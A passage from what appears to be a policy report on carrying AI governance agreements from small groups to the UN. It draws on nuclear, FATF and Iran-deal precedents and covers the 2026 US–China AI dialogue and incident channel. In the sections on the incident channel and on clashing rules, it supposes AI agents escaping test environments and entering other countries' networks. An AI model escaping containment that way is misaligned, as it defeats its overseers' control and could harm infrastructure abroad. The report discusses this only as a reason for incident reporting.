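1. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep it.
2. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically.

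A veto could therefore only help to bring the sanctions back. Russia accepted this, although it meant giving up its usual power to protect Iran.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, but nearly all the other Council members said it had lost that right by leaving, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

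Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the clause was due to expire. China and Russia called the move invalid and refused to recognise it. The United States was at war with Iran by 2026.

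The clause worked as intended, because no veto stopped the sanctions from returning. But it could not make China and Russia apply them, and the Council's endorsement did not stop a new American president from abandoning the deal. An AI agreement that depended on one administration would have the same weakness, even if the Council endorsed it unanimously.

### What the transfers had in common

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | FATF standards | Iran deal |
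|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the great powers | Washington and Moscow shared a draft before the Assembly debated it | The G7 began alone; Russia had joined and China was an observer by 2005 | The permanent five negotiated the deal |
| Text that reached the UN | A joint draft, which the sponsors then adjusted | Recommendations already in use for years | A complete deal, attached to the resolution |
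| What other states gained | Civilian nuclear technology, and neighbours without the bomb | Easier dealings with foreign banks | Permission to trade with Iran again |
| Who ran it | The IAEA | FATF and regional bodies | The IAEA and a commission of the participants |

These cases suggest four conditions for carrying an agreement from a small group to the whole UN: the great powers agree first, the text is largely finished, latecomers gain something by accepting it, and a body exists to run it. FATF is a partial exception because it started without two of the Security Council's five permanent members. It could start without them because its members controlled the banks that everyone else needed.

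Three cases that reached the UN cannot show how often such attempts fail. One that failed was the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. The United States, Japan, the EU and a few others finished the text in 2010 and hoped it would become a wider standard, but it offered too little to countries that might join later. China, India and Brazil had taken no part in the negotiations and saw mostly new burdens in it. The European Parliament rejected the agreement in 2012, and only Japan ratified it.

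### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to the joint draft of 1968 would be an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments had only a little to build on. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 without reaching an agreement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

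The subject returned in September 2026 as part of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of those talks. On 21 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents. Senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

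Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. They agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. In separate statements, the White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China called it the AI Dialogue and said "in November", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two names probably refer to the same subject, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

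The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make relations more durable, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the AI dialogue originated in trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs might interrupt it.

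#### What the channel still lacks

The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, the Chinese government would need to know quickly that nobody had sent them.

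A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more exact model than a hotline alone. The two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events, including an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. A similar list for AI might begin with any agent that leaves its test environment and reaches a system in the other country.

Some Chinese officials apparently want that kind of detail. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on a person close to the Chinese negotiators for its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It expected the November round to work on a shared way to grade risks and on notification rules, including deadlines and consequences for failing to report. It also wanted more countries to have a voice.

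Bessent's plans were less legalistic. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, suggested starting with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Such exchanges may be the most either side would accept at present.

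#### Did the November round take place?

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, but their officials probably did not hold the detailed round of the dialogue that both governments had announced. Public accounts of the meeting do not mention a separate session. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round as scheduled for that month and reported no result. The governments may count the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue.

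The main reported result concerns military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

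BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but the Chinese account does not mention one. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how even the military understanding will work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target, or that someone approves an operation and lets the software do the rest.

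Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. This would narrow one way around export controls, but analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the curbs would test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

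### How AI measures up

On the first condition, the United States and China agree that they should warn each other about serious incidents, but they do not agree on limits. Abiri argues that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. That would bring the talks closer to a rule other countries could adopt, but also closer to the regulation that Washington opposes.

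There is also no joint text to bring to the whole UN. There are only two separate statements with a sentence or two on an incident channel, while the joint draft of 1968 contained complete articles on inspections and withdrawal.

The other two conditions look somewhat easier to meet. Countries without frontier developers would gain from early warnings, since an escaped agent can reach their hospitals and ministries as easily as American ones. A body to run the system is only partly in place. The UN's scientific panel could analyse incident reports, but it has no mandate to test models. The international network of government testers has the skills to test them, but China was not a founding member.

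The United States might also agree on something with China and then refuse to take it to the UN. This problem did not arise in 1968, when both superpowers wanted the General Assembly's approval. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that the UN should have the central role in governing AI and that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI during his visit to Shenzhen.

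### Through the G20 in 2027

Britain plans to pursue AI standards through the G20, which would be a step between a small group and the whole UN. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India, the European Union and the African Union. An American government that rejects UN control might find it easier to accept a G20 standard.

The G20 has already adopted an AI text from a smaller group. In June 2019, about a month after the OECD adopted its recommendation on AI, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from it. China, Russia and India accepted values that rich countries had written, such as transparency and human-centred AI. The G20 acted quickly mainly because the principles were general and required no inspections. Countries would be less willing to accept a British proposal on testing before release.

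The two coalition declarations of 2026 have only loose links to the UN. The Call for Control asks for a new institution, which gives its signatories a reason to raise the idea at the UN, but no UN body has to respond. The Paris Call's signatories mostly made commitments that they would carry out themselves, though the standard format they plan for evaluation results could be useful to the UN panel. The G7's Hiroshima Friends Group shows that a small group's text can attract dozens of supporters without becoming any stronger.

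The Center on International Cooperation describes the coalitions, the US–China deal and the UN's processes as three scales of AI governance, and suggests that they might eventually come together at the UN. The most likely subject is incident reporting. The United States and China could define a serious incident, the G20 could adopt the definition under Britain's presidency, and the General Assembly could recommend it to all member states during its review of the Global Digital Compact from September 2027. If the five permanent members wanted a legal duty, the Security Council could then order states to report incidents, much as it ordered them to control dangerous materials in resolution 1540. No government has announced such a plan, and it would stall at the first step if the United States and China left their channel undefined.

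### When states choose the easiest venue

Using several venues lets a state take an issue to whichever one suits it best, a practice scholars call forum shopping. This drawback is easy to miss in the three precedents. In the 1980s the United States was dissatisfied with the UN's intellectual property agency, where developing countries had many votes. It moved the subject into world trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in exchange, and obtained much stricter rules in 1994.

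Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states benefit from this fragmentation because they can abandon a venue that no longer serves them, while weaker states struggle to hold a coalition together across many separate negotiations. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer showed that weaker states can also switch venues. After 1994, developing countries pressed for looser drug patent rules through health and human rights bodies, and in 2001 trade ministers confirmed that countries could put public health first. But staffing talks in several cities is much easier for the US government than for a small ministry in Malawi.

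Governments can already choose among many international AI initiatives. A government that finds the Call for Control too strict can sign the Pax Silica declaration, which favours growth over regulation, and still say that it cooperates internationally on AI. China has its own new organisation, whose members may come to prefer different standards from those of American allies.

Separate venues can also produce rules that clash. A UN protocol adopted in 2000 lets countries restrict genetically modified crops when the science is uncertain, whereas trade law requires a scientific risk assessment. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's restrictions, a trade panel declined in 2006 to apply the protocol, partly because those three countries had not joined it. Rules for reporting AI incidents could clash in a similar way. If one system covers every escape by an AI model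 from a test environment and another covers only escapes that cause damage, a company may have to report a harmless escape to Brussels but not to Beijing.

### One central body or several linked ones

Some researchers would avoid these problems by having a single international institution govern AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) sets out the arguments, using the history of trade, environmental and arms control bodies. A central body would have more political weight than several separate ones, and it would be cheaper for small states to attend. Governments would also have fewer other bodies to turn to if they wanted to avoid its rules.

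Their first argument against a central body is that a large institution can take years to negotiate while AI keeps changing. They also consider a central body brittle, because if its founders choose the wrong mandate or a few states capture it, there may be no alternative institution to turn to. The three researchers conclude that much depends on the body's design, and that getting stuck with an inadequate one could be worse than fragmentation.

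In a 2011 study of climate policy, Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that loosely linked institutions can adapt better than a single one, because governments can try different approaches and move ahead on one subject while another is blocked. Overlap between institutions also gives governments a back-up. When the Geneva talks failed to ban landmines, Canada could start again in Ottawa.

That reply is strong in the case of AI in 2026. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel, but it still supports the G7's reporting system, belongs to the network of government testers and has agreed on an incident channel with China. If one UN agency had run all of this work, the United States' objection to the panel might have ended its participation in all of it. A UN advisory body considered an AI agency in 2024 and did not recommend creating one at that stage.

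Several bodies can try different approaches, but states will learn little from this unless someone compares the results. A second body is a useful back-up only if the states that matter will use it. The case for several bodies is much weaker for inspections. Neither the United States nor China would want two inspection teams with different rules in its data centres, and a developer that failed one team's inspection could appeal to the other team.

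Nuclear controls rely on both a global agency and smaller groups. The IAEA does most of the inspecting, while smaller groups deal with gaps in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls, without reopening the treaty or waiting for the General Assembly. Chip-exporting countries could coordinate controls on AI chips in a similar way, even if the United States and China later agreed on a single inspectorate for data centres.
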